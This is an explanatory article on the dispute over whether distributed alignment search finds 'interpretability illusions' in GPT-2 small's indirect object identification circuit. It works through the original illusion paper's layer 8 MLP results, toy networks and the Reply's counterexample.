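# The dispute over distributed alignment search and "interpretability illusions" in the indirect object identification task

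## What is being patched, and who disagrees about it?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding where a neural network represents a given piece of information. It learns a direction among the network's activations, which researchers test by overwriting the activations along it and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that this test can succeed even when the model does not normally use the direction, and called such a success an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label. They hold that these cases reflect how networks ordinarily represent information, and that the test for illusions can reject good explanations.

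Both the illusion paper and the Reply belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms that a trained model runs. Both examine how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, does one narrow grammatical task.

### Activation patching, whole and partial

An activation is a number that a unit inside the network produces while processing an input. The activations of one component together form a vector. Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, is a way to find out what a component contributes to an answer.

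Makelov and colleagues explain activation patching with an example about landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces that component's activation with the stored one, so all later layers compute from the stored value. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

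The Colosseum sentence is the base, the input whose run the researcher alters. The Eiffel Tower sentence is the source, which the replacement comes from. The illusion paper's patching formula labels the source A and the base B, and the Reply reverses these labels.

Replacing a whole component is a blunt operation, because one component may carry several pieces of information at once. Many interpretability researchers also accept the linear representation hypothesis, on which a model encodes a feature as a direction in activation space (or a small set of directions) and not as a single neuron. Subspace patching follows from that idea. The researcher picks a vector v of length 1 and replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it:

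h_patched = h_base + ((h_source − h_base)·v)v

The dot product measures how much the source and base activations differ along v, and the formula adds that amount of v to the base activation. The patched activation therefore has the source's value along v and the base's value in every direction perpendicular to v.

### How DAS learns a direction

The formula does not specify which v to use. Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed DAS as a way to find it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Earlier work had matched each variable with its own group of neurons by brute-force search through the possible groups. Geiger and colleagues objected that a network may spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also helps represent something else, and that no search over groups of neurons will then find it.

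They illustrate this with a tiny network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons hold the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" when their values add up to more than 1.8. The base input (false, true) gives hidden values of about (−0.34, 0.94). Changing only the first input to true should change the answer to "true".

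- Copying the first neuron from the source (true, true) gives (0.60, 0.94). The sum is 1.54 and the answer stays "false".
- Copying both neurons from the source (true, false) gives (0.94, 0.34), which is simply the source's own run. The sum is 1.28 and the answer is again "false".
- Patching along v = (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28) from either source. The sum is 1.88 and the answer becomes "true".

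The variable "first input" was in the network all along, but at an angle to the neurons.

In a real model nobody knows the angle beforehand, so DAS learns it. The researcher first writes a high-level causal model, a small program with named variables that might describe what the network does, and chooses a place in the network and a number of dimensions to search. For each pair of base and source inputs, the program computes the correct answer for the base input if the chosen variable took its value from the source. DAS patches the network along its current directions, compares the network's output with that answer, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's weights stay frozen. DAS learns the directions as a rotation matrix. It rotates the activation, swaps the chosen coordinates and rotates back. With a single coordinate, this is the patching formula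 above.

DAS did much better than older methods in the first experiments. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether the objects in two pairs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They asked whether the network first computes whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. With the best directions DAS found, the patched network agreed with that account every time. Brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60% agreement, and the neuron-aligned solution closest to the DAS one reached 73%.

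Two results in the same paper bear on the later dispute. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance. In small networks DAS could not improve on chance, but once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, it found directions that partly steered the output. They took this as evidence that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure, though it also shows that DAS can exploit such structure when the space is large enough. In their other main experiment, on a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word entails another. A second search then split that representation almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the perfect score had not settled what the directions represented.

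### The task and its circuit

In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose the task because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other. GPT-2 small gave a higher probability to the right name than to the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

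GPT-2 small has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which move information between word positions, followed by an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. The heads and MLP layers add their outputs to the residual stream, a running sum at each position that later layers use as input.

Wang and colleagues traced the task to a circuit of 26 attention heads. At the second "John", some early heads detect that the name has occurred before and register where. Four S-Inhibition heads, two in layer 7 and two in layer 8, carry this information to the end of the sentence, where the model must produce its answer. ("S" stands for the subject, the repeated name.) Name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 use it to attend to "Mary" instead of "John", and they copy the name they attend to into the output. Disabling all three main name movers reduced the model's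 preference for the right name by only 5%, because backup name movers, some of them in layer 11, took over.

The S-Inhibition heads pass on two signals: which name is repeated, and where that name first appears. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' output with their output on altered sentences. They measured the effect by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the repeated name, which averaged 3.55 before any change. Reversing only the signal about which name is repeated lowered it to 1.77. Reversing only the position signal lowered it to −0.99, meaning that the repeated name now scored higher on average. Position is the stronger signal, and both later papers search for it.

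Within one sentence pattern, that signal needs only two values, since the repeated name comes either first or second in the opening clause. A variable with two values might fit on a single direction, so name position is a natural target for DAS. Suppose the base is the sentence about Mary and John above, and the repeated name comes first in the source. A successful patch makes the model treat the first name, Mary, as the repeated one, so it should now answer "John", even though the correct answer to the base sentence is "Mary".

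Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to produce this reversal on several hundred pairs of sentences, and tested the result on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. They searched in two places, both at the last word. One was the 768-dimensional residual stream after layer 8, which the position signal must pass through to reach the name movers. The other was inside the layer 8 MLP, which expands its input into 3,072 hidden activations and then maps them back to 768 dimensions with a matrix called the down-projection.

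That MLP layer sits between the heads that write the position signal and the heads that read it, but it has no significant role in the circuit. The illusion paper uses "illusory" for a direction found there that nonetheless controls name position. The evidence for leaving the layer out of the circuit was incomplete. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads and left the role of MLP layers to future work. They found that the model still did the task well when they disabled any single MLP layer after the first, but failed when they disabled all of those layers together.

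### Two ways to score a patch

The illusion paper relies mainly on the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD), the share of the model's preference for the right name that a patch removes:

FLDD = (logit difference before − logit difference after) / logit difference before

If the logit difference is 3.5 before the patch, the model rates the right name about 33 times as likely as the repeated one. A patch that lowers the difference to 1.4 removes 60% of it, so FLDD is 60%. A patch that lowers it to −0.7 has an FLDD of 120%, and any value above 100% means the model now prefers the repeated name. A negative FLDD means the patch strengthened the preference for the right name. Researchers average the score over many pairs.

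The Reply uses interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patched runs in which the model gives the answer that the high-level program predicts. If a researcher patches 200 pairs with opposite name positions and the model switches to the predicted name in 140 of them, IIA is 70%. Makelov and colleagues report the same quantity alongside FLDD but call it interchange accuracy.

The two scores can differ widely. If a patch lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.4 in every run, FLDD is 60% but IIA is zero, because the model never changes its answer. Researchers disagree about which score better reflects a real effect. IIA also depends on words other than the two names. On the illusion paper's test sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one about 99% of the time, but answered with the right name only about 91% of the time, because a third word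 occasionally outranked both.

### The papers and their authors

Lange, Makelov and Nanda posted an earlier version of the illusion argument on the forum LessWrong in 2023. The full paper followed as a preprint on 28 November 2023. Nanda supervised the project and supplied the original idea, while Makelov and Lange did the work within SERI MATS, a training programme in AI safety research. The Reply appeared on 23 January 2024. Its seven authors include all five who wrote the original DAS paper, among them its joint first authors, Atticus Geiger and Zhengxuan Wu.

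Geiger contributed to both sides of the dispute. In the November preprint, Makelov and colleagues thank him for help with writing parts of the paper and for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative". He is the third of four authors on the version published under the same title at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Wu and colleagues, in turn, thank Makelov, Lange and Nanda for comments on an earlier draft of the Reply.

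The conference version makes a narrower claim than the preprint, though it keeps the word "illusion" in its title and the same table of results for the IOI task. In the preprint's abstract, Makelov and colleagues say that the aims of changing a model's behaviour through a subspace and explaining that behaviour by the subspace "diverge". In the conference abstract, they attribute the illusions to "naïve approaches to subspace interventions", and in the introduction they add that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset.

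## What did the illusion paper find, and why did it speak of an illusion?

A patch along a direction v can change a model's answer only if v has two properties. The source and base activations must differ along v, because otherwise the patch adds nothing, and moving the activation along v must be able to alter the output. A direction that the model uses to carry a piece of information has both properties. Makelov and colleagues noticed that v can also get one property from each of two unrelated directions, neither of which carries the information to the output.

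A causally disconnected direction supplies the difference between inputs. The activation along it may vary from sentence to sentence, but a researcher can set it to anything without changing the output. A dormant direction supplies the influence on the output. It hardly varies across normal inputs, so patching it with values from other normal inputs does almost nothing, but an unusual value changes the output substantially. Adding two such directions, at right angles and each of length 1, gives

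v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

Source and base differ along this v only because of its disconnected part. The patch then adds the difference along the whole of v, dormant part included. The activation therefore moves along the dormant direction by

½ (h_source − h_base)·v_disconnected

even though source and base had the same value there. The ½ arises because the weight 1/√2 counts twice, once when the formula measures the difference and once when it adds v. Makelov and colleagues prove that equal parts give the strongest push. For a mix at angle α the push is proportional to cos α sin α, which peaks at 45 degrees.

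### A network with three hidden units

A toy network shows the effect. It multiplies a number x by w1 = (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden values, then takes their dot product with w2 = (0, 2, 1) to get its output. The hidden values are (x, 0, x) and the output is 2·0 + 1·x = x, so the network copies its input. Only the third unit passes x to the output. The first unit also holds x but isn't connected to the output. The second unit is connected, but its value is always 0.

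Let the base be x = 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1), and the source x′ = 5, with hidden values (5, 0, 5). A patch that transfers the input should change the output from 1 to 5.

- Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and output 5.
- Patching the first unit gives (5, 0, 1) and output 1.
- Patching the second unit changes nothing, since it is 0 in both runs.
- Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1) and output 2·2 + 1 = 5.

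In the last case, source and base differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The third unit still holds the base's 1. The other 4 in the output comes from the second unit, which is 0 on every input without a patch. The same is true for any pair of numbers, so outputs alone can't distinguish this patch from the patch on the third unit.

The hidden values (3, 2, 1) could never occur in a normal run. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that patching often pushes activations outside their normal range in this way. They saw this with all three techniques they tested, including a variant of DAS. They consider it harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation, and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway. They think that which of these applies depends on what the researcher wants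 to claim.

### The test on the layer 8 MLP

In a real MLP layer the disconnected directions are easy to find. The layer 8 MLP's hidden activations affect the rest of the model only through the down-projection, here called W. Because W reduces 3,072 dimensions to 768, it must erase at least 2,304 of them, three quarters of the space. Any direction v splits into a nullspace part v_null, which W erases, and a perpendicular rowspace part v_row, which it can pass on. With Δ for the difference between the source and base activations, a patch along v changes the layer's output by

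(Δ·v_null + Δ·v_row) W v_row

The test is to patch along v_row alone, rescaled to length 1. This removes the term Δ·v_null, the variation that the model normally discards. If the effect survives, that is evidence against an illusion, but if it collapses, the discarded variation was driving it. Wu and colleagues object that even the third unit of the toy network fails this test.

Makelov and colleagues applied it to the directions that DAS had found for name position, with these results:

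| What the patch replaces | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Rowspace part of the MLP direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Nullspace part of the MLP direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Rowspace part of the residual direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
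| Nullspace part of the residual direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |

(The caption to these results in Makelov and colleagues' conference version describes FLDD the wrong way round, as if a higher score meant a less successful patch. The definition in its text is the one used here.)

Patching along the MLP direction removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name. Removing the nullspace part of the direction reduced that effect by about 70%. Replacing the whole layer, which should transfer everything the layer contributes about name position, slightly increased the preference for the right name.

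Other measurements mostly fit the proposed mechanism. The nullspace and rowspace parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal split that the theory predicts. Activations along the nullspace part separated the two name orders much more clearly than those along the rowspace part. But the rowspace part was only approximately dormant, since patching it alone still gave an FLDD of 13.5%.

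Makelov and colleagues also measured what the layer adds to the residual stream along the direction that the name mover heads respond to. This contribution normally depended only weakly on name position, but after the patch the dependence was strong and reversed.

An accuracy of 4.2% means the patch rarely changed the model's answer. The authors reply that one component shouldn't be expected to change it reliably. Four heads write the position signal and mainly three read it, so intervening on one of them would also often fail to flip the answer. Three components that each shifted the preference by half would flip it reliably. By this argument, 46.7% is a notable effect for a single component, but that effect is still far from controlling the model's behaviour.

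### The direction they call faithful

Patching along the residual direction worked much better, reversing the model's preference on average and changing the answer in about three quarters of cases. Patching only the direction's rowspace part kept most of the effect.

"Rowspace" has a looser meaning here, because every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 can affect some later component, so there is no true nullspace to remove. Makelov and colleagues instead used the 192 dimensions that determine where the three main name movers attend. The part of the residual direction outside those dimensions had an FLDD of 13.9% by itself, so it was not fully disconnected. About 91% of the direction's length lay inside the 192 dimensions, compared with an expected 50% for a random direction.

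Stronger support comes from a direction found without DAS. The authors computed which change to the residual stream would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other, and averaged the result over many sentences. This attention direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the residual direction, where 1 means identical and two random directions would typically score about 0.03. Patching along the attention direction gave an FLDD of 111.5% and an accuracy of 45.1%. The two methods thus led to similar directions, even though DAS used only the model's answers and the other method used only the workings of three heads.

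The researchers also checked which heads and MLP layers write to the residual direction. Of those they examined, only the S-Inhibition heads, the known source of the position signal, contributed differently depending on the order of the names. The layer 8 MLP wrote to the direction only when the researchers patched it.

In the table, the faithful direction and the suspect one both scored higher than the whole activation that contains them. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied this pattern across many models and tasks. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part's effect can exceed the whole's only if the rest has an opposing effect. They traced most of the excess to training objectives that keep rewarding a larger effect. The illusion paper used an objective of this kind, which maximised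 a difference in logits. A high DAS score is therefore weak evidence by itself for either direction. The case for the residual direction rests on its agreement with the attention direction and on the heads that write to it.

### Controls

DAS can choose among directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so overfitting was a worry. All the scores above come from test sentences with new names and wording. The authors also trained DAS on sentences with only two names, and the resulting directions did much better on the training sentences than on new ones, so overfitting is a danger with little data. But in layers far from the position signal, even these overfitted directions had only small effects, so overfitting alone does not explain the result in layer 8.

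Makelov and colleagues also tested whether the MLP represents name position in more than one dimension, by training DAS to find 100-dimensional subspaces. In the MLP, FLDD rose to 62% and accuracy to 13%. They then split each of the 100 directions into its nullspace and rowspace parts and patched all 200 parts as separate directions. This replaces more of the activation than before, but a difference in the nullspace can no longer change the activation in the rowspace. FLDD fell to 17% and accuracy to 2%. In the residual stream, the same procedure changed FLDD only from 190% to 200% and accuracy only from 89% to 86%.

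The most telling control used an MLP layer with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were as large as those of the real layer. The researchers ran it alongside the real layer, because replacing that layer might have made the model produce nonsense. They then patched the random layer and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. DAS found a direction in the random layer that lowered the logit difference even more than the original MLP direction had. A random layer has learned nothing about names, but it receives the position signal from the residual stream and can write to the direction that the name movers read. Success with DAS in this location is therefore no evidence that training gave the layer a role in the task.

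### Why "illusion", and what else it could be

The paper speaks of an illusion mainly because the MLP direction depends on its nullspace part. If most of the effect disappears when variation that the model always discards is removed, the authors find it hard to accept the direction as an account of how the model works. They admit that calling an explanation illusory presupposes a true one, and that nobody has a satisfactory definition of the true mechanistic explanation of a model.

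They also concede that the MLP might instead contain two real subspaces for name position whose effects normally cancel. Patching the whole layer would then change both and have no net effect, while patching only one would change the output.

The toy network illustrates this reading. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. Patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 gives (3, −2, 1) and lowers the output by 4, to −3. Patching both directions at once gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. A disconnected and a dormant direction can therefore equally well be described as two active directions whose effects cancel, because the active directions lie along the sum and difference of the other two.

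The paper goes further in an appendix, rotating the coordinates of the toy network's hidden layer so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes one of the axes. In these coordinates, the supposedly illusory direction carries the input to the output, while one of the other two axes is disconnected and the other is dormant. The network behaves exactly the same, and nothing in its arithmetic makes one description truer than the other.

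For GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation the less likely explanation, for three reasons:

- The suspect direction does not depend on what the MLP has learned, as the random layer shows. They call it a "necessity of linear algebra".
- Strong features that almost exactly cancel seem unlikely to be common.
- Circuits for particular tasks tend to use few components. If every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a direction, it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the computation.

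These reasons differ in strength. The random layer undermines the inference that a successful patch has found a learned representation, but it does not show that the trained layer's subspaces are unused. The second reason rests on a judgement of plausibility, though the paper cites attention heads that work against other heads. The third supports the claim that some of these directions are illusory but does not settle the case of layer 8.

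All three depend on the assumption, which the paper states openly, that attention heads and MLP layers are meaningful units. In GPT-2, a rotation like the one in the toy network would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of other components. The paper argues against such mixing because heads and MLP layers seem to do different kinds of work, with heads dominating tasks like IOI and MLP layers helping to recall facts. A researcher who rejects this assumption has much less reason to call the MLP direction illusory.

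### Why the effect should be common

Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the illusion only in the IOI task and in factual recall, but they expect it wherever an unused MLP layer sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Suppose an early component writes a two-valued feature along some residual direction, and a later component reads it there. The illusion can then arise if an MLP layer between them meets just two conditions.

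It needs a direction in its hidden activations that W maps onto the feature's residual direction. Such a direction exists if W has full rank, meaning that its outputs can point anywhere in the residual stream. The illusion paper found that the MLP weights in all twelve layers of GPT-2 small were effectively of full rank. If the layer does not normally write the feature, the direction in the hidden activations is dormant or nearly so.

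It also needs a disconnected direction along which the feature's two values differ. The MLP layer receives the feature as part of its input, and its first weight matrix preserves the information while expanding the input into four times as many dimensions. The nonlinear function that follows could destroy the information, so the researchers tested whether it survives. They added or subtracted a random direction in the residual stream and trained a classifier to tell from the MLP's hidden activations whether they had added or subtracted it. The classifier was right 83% of the time on average when the change was a thousandth as long as the residual activation, and 99.6% of the time when it was a tenth as long. A further analysis indicated that the geometry of the activations largely survives projection onto the nullspace in every layer except the first.

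This makes it plausible that most such layers contain suitable directions, but it does not predict how strongly patching along them would change the answer. Wu and colleagues agree that the effect will be common, though they see it as an ordinary fact about the geometry of representations.

### The authors' advice

Makelov and colleagues still recommend DAS, which found both the direction they call faithful and the one they call illusory, but they recommend using it at bottlenecks, above all in the residual stream. Everything that earlier layers have computed at a word position passes through the residual stream there, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP layer. In the conference version, they say that a direction at such a bottleneck cannot be both causal and dormant. This is too strong as a general rule, because the hidden layer of their own toy network is the only route from input to output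 and yet contains the dormant unit. In the preprint, they say only that patching in the residual stream is "less prone to illusions".

Their other recommendation, to check a direction by more than its effect on the final answer, is therefore just as important. In the IOI task, that meant finding out which heads write to the direction and which read from it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes experiments that follow both recommendations, patching in the residual stream and also inspecting what each subspace represents. Its method divides the activation space into subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible, rather than looking for the subspace with the largest patching effect. That should rule out the toy network's misleading direction, because the values along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 are always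 equal in normal runs.

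## Does the Reply show that the definition of an illusion is wrong?

Makelov and colleagues proposed several checks for the illusion. Wu and colleagues turned the main check into a formal definition, applied it to the toy network, and argued that even the direction both sides regard as good counts as an illusion under it.

With v_row for the rowspace part of v, their definition is

illusion effect = (result of patching along v) − (result of patching along v_row)

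The result can be any output the researcher measures, such as a logit difference. If patching along v changes this output as intended, and patching along v_row changes it much less, v counts as illusory.

### The counterexample and a missing rescaling

The toy network's output weights are (0, 2, 1), so changes in any direction perpendicular to that vector don't affect the output. The third unit, (0, 0, 1), carries the input to the output. Its direction is therefore the sum of a nullspace part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a rowspace part, (0, 0.4, 0.2).

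If the base is 1 and the source is 5, their hidden values differ by (4, 0, 4). The dot product of this difference with the rowspace part is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The patch adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16) to the base activation, which raises the output from 1 to 1.8. Patching the third unit itself raises it to 5, so four fifths of the effect is lost when only the rowspace part is patched. Wu and colleagues conclude that the test wrongly rejects the direction.

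The arithmetic is right, but the rowspace part has a length of only about 0.45, and the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. Makelov and colleagues specify a patch along the subspace that the rowspace part spans, which doesn't depend on the vector's length. Wu and colleagues know that the original code rescales the vector, and they say in a footnote that rescaling would make the illusion effect even larger because both parts are shorter than 1.

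Rescaling the vector to unit length removes the effect. The formula uses the vector twice, to measure the difference and to apply the change, so the size of the patch is proportional to the square of the vector's length. The squared length here is 0.2, so rescaling it to 1 makes the patch five times as large. The rescaled vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, the difference along it is 4/√5, and the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8). The hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, the same as when patching the third unit itself.

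The direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory, (1, 1, 0)/√2, does no worse:

| Direction | Output after patching along it | Rowspace part, not rescaled | Rowspace part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Mixed direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect and the good one keeps only 20%, so the test wrongly ranks the mixed direction higher. With rescaling, both directions pass. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot pick out the good direction in this network. But the properly scaled test fails because it accepts the mixed direction, not because it rejects the third unit.

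This is because the toy network outputs a single number. The rowspace of its output weights is therefore one-dimensional, so every direction that affects the output has the same rowspace part after rescaling. Patching along that part always gives the same result as replacing the entire hidden layer.

(Makelov and colleagues do leave a rowspace part unscaled in one experiment, on editing facts in a model. The vector in that experiment has no fixed length to begin with.)

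### What the test measures in an MLP layer

An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 768 outputs, so different directions can have different rowspace parts. Write u for the rescaled rowspace part and Δ for the difference between the source and base activations. The patch changes the layer's output by

(Δ·u) W u

The part of Δ that W maps to zero is perpendicular to u, so it contributes nothing to Δ·u. The patch therefore depends only on differences that the layer normally passes on. If the layer's output is the same for source and base, the patch has no effect.

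Wu and colleagues say that an illusion arises essentially whenever the patched representation is not perpendicular to the nullspace. That is true of their unscaled rowspace patch but not of the rescaled one. Suppose source and base differ only along v, so Δ = cv. The original patch changes the layer's output by cWv. The rescaled rowspace patch changes it by the same amount, however much of v lies in the nullspace, because rescaling the vector restores the factor lost in measuring the difference. The effect shrinks only if source and base differ along the erased part of v by more than that part's share of v's length would predict.

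In layer 8, about 70% of the effect disappeared even though rescaling made the rowspace patch larger. The rowspace part had a length of about 0.75, so without rescaling the patch would have been little more than half as large. The error in the toy calculation therefore gives no reason to doubt the GPT-2 result.

The toy network can also show why the test is more informative in GPT-2, where the position signal travels through the residual stream and bypasses the MLP layer. The toy equivalent is to treat only the first two units as the component under study and let the third bypass it. Patching along (1, 1) / √2 within that component still changes the output from 1 to 5. The direction's rowspace part is now the second unit alone, which is 0 in both runs, so patching along it leaves the output at 1, as does replacing the whole component. These results resemble those in layer 8, where patching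 along the direction had a clear effect, patching along its rowspace part had a much smaller effect, and patching the whole layer had a slightly negative effect.

So whether the mixed direction passes the same test depends on where the researcher draws the boundary of the component. If the component includes the genuine pathway, as in the original toy network, removing the nullspace part leaves a direction that mixes the dormant unit with the unit the network actually uses.

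Even with a suitable boundary, the test does not distinguish a dormant direction from an active one whose effect is cancelled by something else in the layer. For example, if two hidden units both hold x and have output weights 1 and −1, the output is always 0. Patching the first unit from 1 to 5 raises the output to 4, but the source and base activations do not differ along the rowspace part of that unit's direction, (0.5, −0.5), so the unit counts as illusory under the test. One could equally say that the first unit writes x to the output and the second removes it.

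### A fact about geometry

Wu and colleagues also make a broader argument that does not depend on their counterexample. As the inputs vary, the activations of a group of neurons cover some region of the activation space, which they call the data-induced submanifold. In the toy network, this region is the line through (1, 0, 1). A network's computation does not require the region to be perpendicular to the directions that the next matrix erases (its nullspace), and in general it will not be. A faithful representation will therefore usually have a component in the nullspace.

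Ordinary neurons also have large nullspace components. The down-projection erases three quarters of the dimensions, so on average three quarters of a single neuron's squared length lies in the nullspace, compared with only about 42% for the suspect direction in layer 8. If a large nullspace component were enough to make a direction illusory, patching a typical neuron would be more suspect than patching the direction that DAS found. Makelov and colleagues cite the direction's "large causally disconnected component" as a reason for calling it illusory, but the component's size is weak evidence, much weaker than the collapse of the effect when the component is removed.

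Wu and colleagues call the phenomenon "a simple fact about the geometry of representations", and they would regard a well-supported case in a real model as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. Their description is correct, but it doesn't refute the original warning. Makelov and colleagues also explain the effect by geometry, and their random MLP layer gives a reason for caution, because a patch can succeed there without any learned representation. The two groups disagree less about the mathematics than about whether a reader would take a successful patch as a claim about the model's normal behaviour.

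One step in the geometric argument is wrong as stated. Wu and colleagues say that interchange interventions operate on the data-induced submanifold "by construction". That is true when a researcher replaces the toy network's entire hidden layer, which gives (5, 0, 5), but not for either subspace patch. Those patches give (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1), and neither point is on the submanifold, which is the line through the origin and (1, 0, 1).

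A patch always inserts a value along v that some real input produces, but the combination of that value with the base's other values may be new. A patch is sure to stay within the normal range only if the quantity it changes can vary independently of everything else in the activation. Name position comes closer to meeting this condition than the toy network's input does, since the same two names can appear in either order, but a direction in a real layer may also carry other information.

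Whether the third unit's patch looks more natural than the other patch depends on the choice of coordinates. In the original coordinates it does, because the values 1, 0 and 5 each occur in the third unit on some normal input, whereas the second unit never normally has the value 2. But measured along (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and the third unit, the activation (3, 2, 1) has the values 5/√2, −1/√2 and 1, each of which also occurs on some normal input. Leaving the normal range therefore cannot by itself distinguish the two patches, which fits the view of Grant, Han and colleagues that such departures are harmless for some claims and pernicious for others.

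### Two descriptions of one network

The choice of coordinates leads to the deepest part of the Reply. Wu and colleagues rotate the first two axes of the toy network's hidden layer by 45 degrees and leave the third alone. The hidden values become x/√2, −x/√2 and x, with output weights √2, √2 and 1. (The Reply prints the first two pairs of numbers differently, but their products are the same.) The network now computes

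x − x + x = x

This is again the cancelling description, in which all three units carry the input and the effects of the first two cancel. A researcher looking for the input could match it to either the third unit or the first rotated unit.

Wu and colleagues treat this as a case of multiple causal abstractions. Under causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, a simple program is a correct account of a network if changing the program's variables has the same consequences as changing the matching parts of the network. More than one program, or more than one way of matching a program to the network, may meet this requirement.

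More interventions can narrow the choice, and Wu and colleagues suggest testing every hidden unit. Patching the second original unit from 5 into 1 changes nothing, but patching the second rotated unit gives 1 − 5 + 1 = −3. This result rules out the claim that the second rotated unit is inactive. It doesn't decide between the description with two cancelling units and the original description, because the first predicts −3 and so does the second, once the researcher works out what the patch does to the original units.

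The Reply adds that several correct abstractions are likely when the network is complex and the program is simple. That is the case here, because the network is a language model and name position is a single variable with two values. By this reasoning, a researcher who finds one direction that behaves like name position should expect that there may be others. Makelov and colleagues would agree, since much of their warning was about this possibility.

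Makelov and colleagues used a different rotation in their appendix, which matters for their answer to the objection. Only the mixed direction is active in their rotation, so nothing cancels, but the other two axes, (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3, each mix all three units.

In GPT-2, the first two toy units correspond to directions inside the MLP layer, and the third corresponds to the signal that bypasses it. The rotation in the illusion paper would therefore have to cross component boundaries, so Makelov and colleagues can respond by defending those boundaries.

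That answer does not work against the rotation in the Reply, which mixes only the first two units and so could take place entirely within the MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues have to rely on their other arguments there, chiefly that strong features rarely cancel almost exactly. They can also object that the Reply's rotation is less simple, because it needs three active units to do what one does in the original coordinates. Simplicity would not rule out the rotation in the illusion paper, which leaves a single active pathway, just as the original coordinates do. To defend their description of layer 8, Makelov and colleagues therefore need both a preference for simple accounts and a belief that component boundaries matter. Both are reasonable working assumptions, but a patching experiment cannot establish either.

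Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that explanatory faithfulness, or how well an explanation fits a model, is therefore well defined. This would partly answer the worry that nobody can say what a true mechanistic explanation is. In the toy network, though, all the rotated descriptions reproduce the hidden activations and the output exactly, so a measure of fit would need another criterion, such as simplicity or respect for component boundaries, to rank one above the others.

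### How the conference version puts it

Makelov, Lange and Nanda are not known to have responded directly to the Reply. The ICLR version of the illusion paper does not cite it. That version differs from the preprint on several of the disputed points, but it does not attribute the changes to the Reply.

The conference paper omits the preprint's long defence of the word "illusion" and its discussion of whether components are the right units. A footnote on the first page refers readers to the preprint as the full version, so the omission is not a retraction. The conference paper also redraws the toy network in rotated coordinates, using the Reply's cancelling rotation instead of the preprint's rotation. Makelov and colleagues state in the caption that once patching extends to arbitrary subspaces, researchers are "forced" to treat the two networks as analytically identical.

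A smaller difference is in the abstract. The version on the conference website says that earlier work on the IOI circuit makes it possible to understand where "the ground truth feature" is. The preprint and the published paper say only "a feature", which avoids implying that there is one true location to find.

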